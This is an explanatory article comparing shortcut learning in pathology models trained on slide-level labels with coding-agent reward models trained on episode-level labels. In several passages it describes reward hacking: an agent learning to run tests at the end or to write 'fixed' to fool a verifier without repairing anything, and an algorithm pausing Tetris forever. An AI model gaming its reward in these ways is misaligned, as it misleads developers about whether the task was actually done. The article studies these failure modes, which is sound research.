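# Shortcut learning in reward models trained on episode-level labels

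## What is an episode-level label, and what is a shortcut?

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI agent's behaviour. Developers use the scores to train the agent or to choose among its attempts at the same task. The reward model learns to score from examples, and very often each example is labelled only with whether the whole run succeeded, not with which actions led to that outcome.

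Medical researchers train diagnostic models on one label per slide because a digital scan of a tissue section is too large to annotate cell by cell. Some of these models have learned to rely on the staining, the scanner or pen marks on the glass instead of signs of the disease. Reward models trained on one label per run might have the same problem, but we need to define some terms before anyone can test this.

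### A coding agent and its reward model

Suppose a developer uses a language model as a coding agent to repair a bug in a software project. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes how such agents inspect the project's files, edit them, run commands and tests, interpret the results and try again. One complete run is an episode, or trajectory. It is a sequence of steps x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, each pairing an observation (what came back from the environment) with an action (what the agent did next). A coding episode can contain hundreds of messages, which makes it much harder to inspect than a single answer.

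An episode-level label is a single mark given to a whole run after it ends. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) collected attempts by two families of coding models, Qwen3-Coder and Claude 4. They marked each attempt as resolved or unresolved by running tests that fail on the buggy code and should pass on the repaired code. This label carries no information about any particular step. If a reward model's design includes step rewards, meaning the part of the episode's score that belongs to each step, the model has to infer them. A process reward model, by contrast, learns from a separate label on each step.

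The label may be slightly wrong even before a reward model is trained on it. Shum and colleagues note that tests taken from real projects are often too specific and sometimes have nothing to do with the bug in question. Passing the tests is therefore not the same as fixing the bug, and the reward model is trained only on whether the tests passed.

### Three forms of the label

Episode-level labels usually take one of three forms, each with its own training loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

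In games and simulated robotics the label is often a number, the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode. (Many formulas give later rewards less weight; work on language models generally does not.) The reward model assigns each step a reward r(xₜ), and training shrinks the squared gap between the total of these and the observed return G:

loss = (G − Σₜ r(xₜ))²

If the return is 3 and the predicted step rewards add up to 2.5, the squared-error loss is 0.25, regardless of how the 2.5 is divided among the steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) uses least squares to estimate step rewards from episode totals. In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021), Ren, Guo and colleagues adapted the method to long episodes by predicting the total from a random sample of the steps. The regression loss is still used, for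 instance as the starting point of *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025). The method assumes that the total is a sum of contributions from single steps. Ren and colleagues give the distance a robot has run as a case where this holds. It is less clear that it holds for a bug repair, since half a repair may be worth nothing.

Often nobody can put a number on an episode but a judge can compare two. The usual treatment is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write S(A) for the score that the reward model gives to episode A. The predicted probability that a judge prefers A to B is σ(S(A) − S(B)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns any difference d into a number between 0 and 1. If the judge did prefer A, then

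loss = −log σ(S(A) − S(B))

If the preferred episode scores two points higher than the other, its predicted probability of being preferred is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. This kind of model can therefore rank two repairs of the same bug, but its score for a single repair has no fixed meaning.

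Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this loss with S equal to the sum of the step rewards. Their judges compared clips of one or two seconds, so each label covered much less than a whole episode. In work on language models, a label normally covers the whole answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which a language model processes the prompt and answer token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and the loss applies only to the output at the last token. Training and use both discard the outputs at earlier tokens, so a reward model built this way has no step rewards to inspect.

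The coding agent's "solved" or "not solved" calls for the remaining form, success classification. Let y be 1 for a solved episode and 0 for an unsolved one, and let p be the model's estimate of the probability of success. The loss is the binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Reward models that estimate success are also called verifiers. Shum and colleagues' verifier is a language model that takes the full record of an attempt as input and outputs a single token, YES or NO. The attempt's score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. If YES has probability 0.6 and NO has probability 0.2, the score is 0.75.

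An outcome reward model, as the textbook defines it, makes a prediction at every token, but the target for each prediction is the label for the whole answer. The individual steps are therefore not supervised separately, though the per-token predictions can make it look as if they are. A mistaken step in an attempt that happens to reach the right answer is labeled 1 like every other step, so nothing in the training labels marks it as wrong.

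### Multiple instance learning

The field of multiple instance learning (MIL) studies how to learn from labels on sets of items when the items themselves have no labels. The sets are called "bags" and the items are called "instances". The term comes from chemistry. *A bag-to-class divergence approach to multiple-instance learning* (2018) explains that the original bags were molecules and the instances were the shapes each molecule can take. A molecule binds to another if at least one of its shapes can bind, and the experimenter observes only whether the molecule binds.

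That example contains the standard MIL assumption. A bag is positive if and only if it holds at least one positive instance. With yₖ for the unknown label of instance k, which is 0 or 1, and Y for the label of a bag of K instances,

Y = max(y₁, …, y_K)

Pathology fits the pattern well, with the whole-slide image as the bag and small tiles cut from it as the instances. Software cuts up the slide because it can be up to 100,000 times larger than an ordinary training image of 256 by 256 pixels, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Digital and Computational Pathology* (Song, Jaume and colleagues, 2024). One tile with a metastasis makes the slide positive, however much healthy tissue surrounds it. Software can also copy the slide's label onto every tile, but Song and colleagues warn that the tile labels become very noisy when only a small part of the slide matters. In theory, an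 outcome reward model's copied labels have the same weakness.

Many problems violate the standard assumption. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) gives the example of classifying photographs by scene. Sand also appears in pictures of deserts, and water in pictures of the sea, so a picture counts as a beach only if it contains patches of both.

A MIL model typically works in three stages. It turns each instance into an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises it), pools the embeddings into one summary of the bag, and predicts the bag's label from the summary. Pooling can be as simple as taking an average or a maximum. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, made it learnable:

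z = Σₖ aₖhₖ

aₖ = exp(wᵀ tanh(V hₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(wᵀ tanh(V hⱼ))

Here hₖ is the embedding of instance k, z is the summary of the bag, and the attention weight aₖ is instance k's share of that summary. The model multiplies each embedding by a learned matrix V, applies the function tanh to map each resulting number to between −1 and 1, and combines these numbers into one raw score using learned coefficients w. (The raised T marks w as a row, so the product is a single number.) A softmax then takes the exponential of each raw score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials for all instances j in the bag, so that every weight is positive and the weights add up to 1. For example, three tiles with raw scores of 0, 0 and 2 get weights of about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. A classifier then computes the probability of a positive label from z.

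The weights are appealing because the model already computes them. Overlaying them on the slide produces a heatmap of the tiles that counted most in the summary. Ilse and colleagues proposed using them to find the instances that trigger the label, but they may not explain the model's decision.

"Attention" is also used more broadly for how transformers, the type of network behind current language models, compute each token's embedding from the embeddings of other tokens through many layers of weights. The formula above is much simpler because it uses a single set of weights over finished embeddings. A verifier built from a language model does not necessarily contain such a set.

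### Episodes as bags

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) linked the two fields in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. They observed that recovering step rewards from returns is a MIL problem, and tested models built on that idea in simulated tasks. An episode is a bag, a step is an instance, the return is the bag's label, and the step rewards are the unobserved instance labels. Their observation covers only returns, and the last column below extends it to the coding agent.

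| In MIL | In pathology | In Early and colleagues | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | Whole-slide image | Episode | One complete attempt |
| Instance | Tile | Step | One edit or command, with its context |
| Bag label | Diagnosis for the slide | Return | Solved or not solved |
| Hidden instance label | Whether this tile shows disease | Step reward | What this step contributed |

The correspondence is inexact in several ways. Ilse and colleagues assume that the instances in a bag have no order and do not depend on one another, but the order of steps in an episode matters. For example, running the tests after an edit checks the repair, while running them before the edit only confirms that the bug exists. Early and colleagues therefore treat the episode as an ordered bag and let each step's reward depend on a hidden state, a running memory of what has happened so far.

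Rewards are also summed, whereas the standard assumption takes a maximum, so a step with a negative reward can cancel a good one in a way that healthy tissue cannot cancel a tumour. The coding agent's label follows neither rule exactly. A correct edit may fix the bug before a later edit breaks the program again, and a bug that needs changes in two files is more like the beach example than the tumour example.

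Preferences fit the comparison even less well, because each label belongs to a pair of bags. We can't tell from a judge's preference for attempt A over attempt B whether either solved the problem. Results about MIL on slides apply to preference-trained reward models only by analogy, and even for returns, the mathematics of the standard assumption does not apply without changes.

### Shortcuts and confounders

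*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. It sorts rules by how far they generalise. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both but fails on examples from a systematically different source, where the intended rule still works.

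They illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. Held-out data from the same source could not have exposed this, since location predicted the answer there too.

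*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that isn't relevant to the intended task, and calls it a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water backgrounds. Others come from how the data was collected, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. For the coding agent, if most of the solved attempts in the training set came from a single model with a recognisable style, that style would predict success even though it doesn't determine whether an attempt solves the task. It would become a shortcut only if the reward model used it to score attempts.

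In causal analysis, a confounder is a common cause of two things that are correlated without either causing the other. Much of the machine learning literature uses the word more loosely for the shortcut feature itself, which the 2024 survey advises against. For slides and episodes, a practical compromise is to call a property a confounder if it varies with the label because of how the data were collected, and so can serve as a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from new ones. Its shortcut was to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and use that to predict pneumonia. The hospital was a confounder because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

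Not every indirect cue is a shortcut. Suppose that attempts ending with a full run of the tests more often solve the task. A reward model that gives credit for the final test run is using a proxy, which may remain reliable on new projects and new agents. The proxy can still fail once an agent trains against it, because the agent can learn to run the tests at the end whether or not it has fixed anything. This problem doesn't arise with slides, which don't change in response to the model that grades them. Geirhos and colleagues count failures like the agent's as shortcuts too, under the name of reward hacking, and give the example of an algorithm that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

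A reward model can therefore select well among finished attempts and still fail as a training reward. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that improved the selection of attempts almost equally, by 4.7% and 4.5%. When each served as the reward for training an agent, one produced steady improvement, while the other led to unstable training that eventually collapsed. The better verifier's AUROC (the chance of ranking a random solved attempt above a random unsolved one) was 0.095 higher, and its scores matched actual success rates about three times as closely. Shum and colleagues attribute the collapse to these two differences. They did not examine which cues the weaker verifier relied on, so the problem may have been a shortcut or just imprecise scoring.

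## What shortcuts have pathology models learned from slide-level labels?

Much of the research on slide-level models relies on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of more than 20,000 digital slides from many hospitals. Hospitals differ in how they preserve and stain tissue, which scanners they use and which patients they treat. If survival rates also differ between hospitals, a network trained on the archive to predict survival could learn to recognize the hospital, the same shortcut the pneumonia detector described earlier took.

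Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, looked for this in more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. Differences between hospitals in the archive made such a shortcut possible. Cancer stage varied significantly between hospitals in all six types. In breast cancer, age, ancestry, the rate of mutations in the gene TP53 and the share of patients whose disease progressed within three years also varied significantly.

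They then trained a network to identify the hospital that had submitted each slide. Its average AUROC for distinguishing one hospital from the rest ranged from 0.964 in squamous lung cancer to 0.998 in clear-cell kidney cancer. A second network, which was given the patients' clinical characteristics instead of the slides, averaged 0.623. Differences in patient mix, as far as the recorded variables capture them, therefore explain little of the result.

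The usual remedy is stain normalisation, in which software adjusts each image's colours to reduce differences in staining. The AUROC stayed above 0.85 with every method and every cancer, even after conversion to greyscale. Colour is only part of a hospital's signature, since measures of texture, which describe how the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related, also differed between hospitals and barely changed with normalisation.

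A pathologist outlined the tumour on each slide, software cut the outlined area into tiles, and every tile received the slide's outcome label. The networks did not use the attention pooling described earlier. Giving every tile the same label is the simplest way to train on slide-level labels, but it risks the noisy tile labels that Song and colleagues warn about. The outlines excluded ink, so the networks probably did not learn from pen marks.

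### An artificial stain at one hospital

A hospital's signature mixes technical differences with real differences between patients. To separate the two, Howard and colleagues took breast cancer slides from a single contributor, the University of Pittsburgh, and trained networks to pick out 23 target slides from 69. They varied how many targets came from tumours without oestrogen receptors, a biological difference that networks can readily detect in tissue. They also varied how many targets had an artificial stain, made by raising hue, saturation and brightness by up to 5%.

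The networks found the targets more accurately as more of them lacked the receptors, but this relationship disappeared as more targets had the artificial stain. The small shift in colour affected their accuracy more than a real difference in biology did. When all 23 targets had the stain, the AUROC was 1.00, and the most effective normalisation only reduced it to 0.934.

Howard and colleagues infer that networks recognise real hospitals so easily mainly because of technical differences, particularly staining, since the AUROCs in the simulation resemble those for hospitals. This resemblance is weaker evidence than the simulation itself. For example, they did not test whether networks detect image compression, which also varies between hospitals and is a strong confounder in TCGA according to other researchers.

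### Preserved-site cross-validation

A network that can identify the hospital doesn't necessarily use that information to predict something else. Howard and colleagues tested whether networks do use it by splitting the same data in two ways.

In ordinary threefold cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into three groups, called folds. They train on two folds, test on the third, and rotate until each fold has served as the test set. Patients from one hospital usually end up in all three folds, so a cue that identifies the hospital works as well in testing as it did in training. Preserved-site cross-validation prevents this:

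1. For each hospital s, count the patients n(s, f) in each class f, such as those with and without a certain mutation.
2. Require every hospital to go, with all its patients, into exactly one of the k folds.
3. Among the assignments that meet this requirement, choose the one that spreads the classes most evenly. With N(f) for the total number of patients in class f, this means minimising

   error = Σ over classes f and folds c of (Σ over hospitals s in c of n(s, f) − N(f)/k)²

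4. Train and test as before, and compare the AUROC with the one from ordinary cross-validation.

If 90 patients have the mutation, each of three folds should contain 30 of them, and a fold with 34 adds 16 to the error. Without the third step, a fold might contain hardly any patients with the mutation, and the AUROC could fall for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. The balance was as good as in ordinary cross-validation for 32 of the 58 features that Howard and colleagues tried to predict. The folds were seriously unbalanced for seven features, all in colorectal cancer.

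Across the 58 features, the AUROC fell by 0.069 on average, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Ordinary cross-validation had made 56 of the features look predictable. The AUROC fell for 51 of these, and predictions for 20 were no longer significantly better than guessing.

| Feature | Cancer | AUROC, ordinary split | AUROC, preserved-site split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
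| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mucinous (mucus-producing) type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| No progression for three years | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| ALK gene fusion | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| PIK3R1 mutation | Squamous lung | 0.614 | 0.386 |

Results hardly changed for most features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade. The networks apparently relied on hospital cues mainly when the tissue gave little evidence of the feature. If a hospital cue predicts the wrong label at new hospitals, we would expect an AUROC well below 0.5, as in the last two rows. Those low values could also be noise, since some of these genetic changes are rare and Howard and colleagues caution that results for rare ones can shift by chance.

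They also looked for the shortcut in individual errors. Among the sites that contributed breast cancer slides, only the University of Chicago had mostly patients of African ancestry. Networks trained with the ordinary split wrongly assigned African ancestry to tiles from Chicago's patients of European ancestry significantly more often than networks trained with the preserved-site split. A network that had learned to associate Chicago's staining with African ancestry would make such errors, but the comparison includes only three patients of European ancestry.

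A drop in AUROC under the preserved-site split shows that a prediction doesn't carry over to other hospitals, but it doesn't prove that the lost cue was technical. Patients differ between hospitals in ways that affect their tumours, and a real link between tissue and mutation might exist at only one hospital. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the split would discard that link along with the differences in staining.

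### Hospital signatures in pretrained networks

A network can pick up a hospital's signature without being trained on hospital names. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) ran tiles from 8,579 TCGA slides from 141 institutions through two existing networks, then trained a small classifier to name the institution from the resulting embeddings. With embeddings from DenseNet121, which had been trained only on non-medical images, the classifier was right 70% of the time for the 24 largest contributors. With embeddings from KimiaNet, a network of the same design trained to classify cancer types in TCGA, it was right more than 86% of the time.

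Dehkharghanian and colleagues conclude that KimiaNet had learned to recognise institutions because this helped it to classify cancers. It would help in this archive, because 57 of the institutions supplied only one type of cancer. KimiaNet might instead have identified the institution from the cancer type, so the team repeated the test within each type. Its embeddings still identified institutions more accurately in every type, by 14% on average.

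Another possible explanation is that training on pathology slides may make a network better at representing everything that varies between them, including staining. The experiment measures what the embeddings contain, not what KimiaNet uses to classify cancers. KimiaNet could not have classified them from the institution alone. Memorial Sloan Kettering, whose slides the classifier identified especially well, supplied slides of 18 types of cancer, so recognising it narrows the diagnosis only to those 18.

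The signature did affect searches for similar slides, a practical task. For each of ten prostate cancer slides from the University of Pittsburgh, Dehkharghanian and colleagues retrieved the five closest matches from a set of 40. They expected around 10 of the 50 matches to come from Pittsburgh, but 43 did.

### Do foundation models still encode the hospital?

Developers increasingly build pathology software on foundation models, which are networks trained on very large collections of slides, usually without diagnostic labels. These models turn tiles into embeddings that developers can reuse for many tasks. Training on such varied data could in principle make a model insensitive to which hospital a slide came from.

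de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each tile they found the 50 tiles with the most similar embeddings and computed a robustness index:

R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same centre)

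with both numbers summed over all tiles. If a typical tile has 30 neighbours of the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, R is 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with an index of 1.2. From the embeddings of another, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier named the centre with 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

Errors also depended on the centre a slide came from. A nearest-neighbour classifier assigns a tile the most common cancer type among the tiles closest to it, so each mistake can be traced to specific neighbours with the wrong cancer type. For two cancer types with slides from all five centres, if the centre had no influence, 20% of these wrong neighbours would come from the tile's own centre. With Phikon-v2, the closest wrong neighbours came from the same centre more than 95% of the time.

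Embeddings also carry information about the scanner. Those in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) mostly grouped slides by scanner instead of by specimen. In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise five scanners from the embeddings of eight foundation models. Its accuracy on a separate dataset was between 98.6% and 100%. Some models are more robust than others, however, and *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) describes a spectrum with no clear line between robust and non-robust models.

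### Does this harm their predictions?

A model can encode which scanner produced an image and still be reliable. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested models on images of single blood cells and found that the scanner was easy to recover from every model's embeddings. However, the ease of recovering it had almost no correlation (−0.09) with how much accuracy fell on other datasets, so judging a model's reliability requires testing its predictions directly.

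Henriksen and colleagues did this for models trained on slide-level labels. They used attention-based MIL to predict survival in colorectal cancer, and tested the models on 2,875 patients with two slides each from the same tumour. A British laboratory had stained and scanned one slide, and a Norwegian laboratory had stained the other and scanned it on five scanners. Henriksen and colleagues then checked how often two images from the same patient led to the same classification. Agreement was about 75% with the least consistent foundation model, 82% with the next, and between 85% and 91% with the other six.

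Some of the disagreement may have come from the tissue, because the British and Norwegian slides were different sections of the tumour, cut to different thicknesses. But the five Norwegian scans showed the same section, and their scores also varied between scanners.

Henriksen and colleagues then added a penalty during training for scoring the same tissue differently on different scanners. Agreement rose above 93% for six of the eight foundation models, and accuracy usually improved too. For example, the average AUROC with Virchow2 rose from 0.63 to 0.73 in predicting whether early colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. If the scanner had been a useful proxy for the outcome, reducing the models' dependence on it should have made them less accurate.

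Sensitivity to the scanner can be a shortcut only if the scanner predicts the label in the training data. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) controlled how strongly the hospital predicted the label. For each of four diagnostic tasks, they took slides from two hospitals and built training sets of constant size with increasingly strong associations between hospital and label. They measured the association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when hospital and label are independent and 1 when each determines the other. If the two classes and the two hospitals are equally common, V = 0.5 means that 75% of the cancers come from one hospital and 75% of the benign slides from the other. In the test set V was always 0, so a model that relied on the hospital would lose accuracy.

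Accuracy fell as V rose across models and datasets, and most combinations of foundation model and pooling method got substantially worse. The labels covered whole slides and only the correlation changed, so this is the clearest evidence that models trained on slide-level labels learn the hospital as a shortcut. The setting was deliberately simple, with two hospitals and two classes per task.

The damage depended heavily on the foundation model. When Carretero and colleagues averaged accuracy over the four tasks and the whole range of V, the best combination scored 85.0% and the worst 65.3%. These averages also reflect how accurate a model was before the hospital became informative. Two models trained on text as well as images, CONCH and KEEP, held up especially well in breast cancer even when V was high. The attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues did slightly better than a transformer-based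 alternative for five of the six foundation models. ComBat, a statistical correction that removes each hospital's average shift and scale from the embeddings, lowered the score in 34 of 48 comparisons.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) reports encouraging robustness for several foundation models on soft-tissue tumours, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an experiment in which the same slides were scanned on different scanners. AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, stayed largely stable, but calibration, meaning how well scores match actual probabilities, shifted with the scanner.

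### Local and slide-wide confounders

Confounders on slides differ in how much of the image they affect. Local confounders appear on only some tiles. Pen marks are the standard example, and others include folds, bubbles and patches of blur. Slide-wide confounders affect every tile. Staining, the scanner and image compression are generally of this kind.

Pathologists often mark cancerous areas in pen. *SliDL*, which describes a software toolbox for processing slides, warns that a model may learn to recognise the pen mark and then be useless on slides without one. The review *Pathology Foundation Models* lists pen marks and staining variations in public datasets among the artefacts that models can exploit. Both papers describe what could happen, and there is much less evidence for these shortcuts than for those involving hospitals and scanners, which have been measured.

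Pen marks are also fairly easy to exclude. In *Weakly supervised detection and classification of basal cell carcinoma using graph-transformer*, a study of skin cancer, every slide had pen marks, some as large as the tissue. The tiling software did not recognise the marks as tissue, so they never reached the training data. *SliDL* includes a network that sorts tiles into tissue, background and artefact so that pen marks can be excluded.

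Some local cues are part of the tissue and harder to filter out. *An annotation-free whole-slide training approach to pathological classification of lung cancer types* describes a model that was trained only on slide labels and used features weakly related to the cancer cells because they helped to tell two types of lung cancer apart. The paper's proposed remedy is to add a few slides with detailed annotations.

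Selecting certain tiles cannot remove a confounder that affects the whole slide. Howard and colleagues excluded ink by using only tissue inside the tumour outline, but their networks could still identify the hospital because tumour tiles also carry the stain. A heatmap can reveal reliance on a pen mark, but if a model relies on staining, the heatmap may still highlight tumour tiles and look correct. Researchers sometimes add artificial confounders to slides to test when attention maps reveal them.

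Slide-wide confounders are also easy to create by accident. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study plan for an AI system that grades prostate biopsies, explains that its patient groups came from different sites, with different scanners and different proportions of severe cancers, so the look of a scan could predict the grade. When a model fails on new slides, the cause can be hard to find. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, note that evaluations rarely link a change in performance to a specific, measurable property of the stain.

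The coding agent's episodes could contain confounders of both kinds. A phrase that one model often writes in its final message would be local, while its style of writing code and comments would run through the whole attempt. Deleting the final message would remove the phrase but not the style. This is only an analogy, since results from slides don't show that reward models use either cue.

### Biological confounders and finer labels

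Some confounders are biological rather than technical. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict a tumour's molecular properties from its appearance. These properties often occur together. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, which describes the same research on more than 8,000 patient samples, gives mutations in the gene BRAF as an example. These mutations often accompany microsatellite instability, a separate feature of the tumour, so a model may predict the mutation by detecting the instability.

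When the researchers tested models within groups that shared such a feature, for instance only tumours with the instability, accuracy fell substantially. For some tasks the models did little better than the tumour grade that pathologists already assign, with just over 80% accuracy compared with about 75%. Better staining or a preserved-site split might not expose this problem, because two biological features can occur together at every hospital. The cue may be a useful proxy in patients who have both features, but it cannot replace a test for the mutation itself.

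Finer labels do not guarantee protection from technical differences either. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested models that locate individual dividing cells, a task with much finer labels than whole-slide diagnosis. The average F1 score, which combines missed cells and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when the training images came from a single other scanner. *Mind the Gap* (2022) trained models to outline tumours and found that using images from several scanners did not fully close the gap between scanners.

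These models failed because they had become dependent on how their training images looked. This is not a shortcut in the strict sense, because if every training image comes from one scanner, the scanner cannot predict which cells are dividing. To find out how much a coarse label adds to the problem, researchers would have to train the same model on the same biased slides, once with slide-level labels and once with finer ones. Howard and colleagues, Carretero and colleagues, and Aubreville each used only one kind of label, so their results show that biased data can mislead a model, but not how much the slide-level label contributes.

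## Why does a coarse label leave room for a shortcut?

A model can learn the wrong rule from episode-level labels for three reasons. The data may be confounded, so that an irrelevant cue predicts the label. Several ways of dividing the credit among the steps may fit the same labels equally well. Or the architecture may permit rules that the task forbids. These causes often occur together, but fixing one may not fix the others.

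### Confounded data

Suppose a developer trains a verifier on 1,000 attempts by a coding agent, half of which succeed. The agent ends each attempt with a short message, which contains the word "fixed" in 95% of the successes and 10% of the failures.

| | Says "fixed" | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Not solved | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The rule "solved if the message says 'fixed'" is right for 475 + 450 = 925 of 1,000 attempts, or 92.5%. If the verifier could also judge the code itself, but with only 90% accuracy, the word "fixed" would be the better single predictor. A real model would probably combine the two and still rely heavily on the word. More data from the same agent would not help, because the rule would still be right 92.5% of the time on a million attempts.

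The word, like the final test run in the earlier example, is a useful proxy only until the agent trains against it. Once every message contains the word, the rule predicts success for every attempt, so its accuracy falls to the success rate, which is 50% if the agent has become no better at repairs. The AUROC falls from 0.925 to 0.5 because every attempt now gets the same score. A verifier that had learned the frequencies in the table would still give each attempt a 475/525, or about 90%, chance of success.

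This correlation came from the agent's habits, not from the coarse label, just as the hospital signatures came from how laboratories prepare slides. But the coarse label allowed the model to give the closing message credit. A reviewer who judged each step separately could have marked the message as contributing nothing to the repair. When one label covers an attempt of 100 steps, the model can learn a predictive cue from any of them.

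### Ambiguous credit

A reward model can fit every training label and still give credit to the wrong step. Suppose a coding agent can take four kinds of step: reading a file, making a correct edit, making a wrong edit and running the tests. Reward function r₁ gives 1 to a correct edit and 0 to everything else. Reward function r₂ gives 1 to a test run and 0 to everything else.

| Episode | True return | Total under r₁ | Total under r₂ |
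|---|---|---|---|
| Training: read, correct edit, test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training: read, read, correct edit, test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training: read, wrong edit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New: read, wrong edit, test | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both functions have a squared-error loss of zero on the training episodes, but r₂ rewards the new episode for testing a repair that doesn't work. Infinitely many functions fit, because the training returns imply only that reading and wrong edits are worth 0 and that a correct edit and a test run are worth 1 together. A correct edit could be worth 3 and a test run −2, for example. More episodes of the same kinds would add no information, but a single episode in which the agent tests a wrong edit would determine the split.

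The ambiguity in this example comes from a gap in the data, since correct edits and test runs always occur together. Some ambiguity remains even without gaps. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what a learner could not determine even from the exact return of every possible episode: the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach, and whether the rewards have been altered by a type of change called potential shaping.

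To apply potential shaping, choose a number Φ(s) for each state s of the environment, with 0 for the starting and final states. Then change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount, the factor by which each reward counts for less than one a step earlier. Let γ be 0.9 and give some intermediate state a Φ of 2. If the agent starts the episode, enters this state and then finishes, the step into the state gains 1.8. The step out of it loses 2, which counts for only 1.8 because it comes one step later. The return is unchanged, although both step rewards have moved by about two points.

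Exact probabilities of preference between whole episodes leave the reward slightly more ambiguous, because Φ can then take any constant value at the start. Comparing fragments of episodes removes almost all the ambiguity in theory, leaving only the rewards of impossible steps undetermined. But this requires unlimited data, judges whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and comparisons as extreme as one step against no steps. The short clips that Christiano and colleagues used are fragments, but Skalse and colleagues did not work out what happens when fragments have a minimum or maximum length.

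Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, where a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. A developer who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment can therefore ignore the ambiguity, but it matters to anyone who uses the step rewards to identify which step repaired the bug.

Changing the environment is riskier because the agent may be able to reach steps it couldn't reach in training, and the training labels don't constrain the rewards for those steps. Skalse and colleagues also prove a stronger result for data that depend only on the expected outcome of each action, such as an expert's demonstrations. If the probabilities of an action's outcomes change in the new environment, the reward learned for that action could have any expected value there. Exact returns for individual episodes contain more information, so this stronger result doesn't apply to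 them.

These theorems describe the best case, with unlimited and accurate data. A real training set covers only some of the possible episodes, so gaps like the one in the table are likely.

### Good return predictions with poor step rewards

Researchers can check whether a model has credited the right steps only if they know the true step rewards. Early and colleagues knew them because they generated their labels with reward functions they had written. They used five tasks in which the reward depends on what happened earlier in the episode.

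In four of the tasks, an agent moves around a square and earns rewards in a treasure zone:

- **Timer:** each step in the zone costs a point during the first 50 steps of the episode and earns a point afterwards.
- **Moving:** the zone slides from side to side.
- **Key:** the zone pays only after the agent has collected a key elsewhere.
- **Charger:** the zone pays more the longer the agent has spent charging.

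The fifth task is a modified version of the game Lunar Lander in which a craft must spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover. For each of the first four tasks, Early and colleagues collected 5,000 episodes of 100 random moves. The reward models received the agent's position and action at each step, but not the time, the key or the charge.

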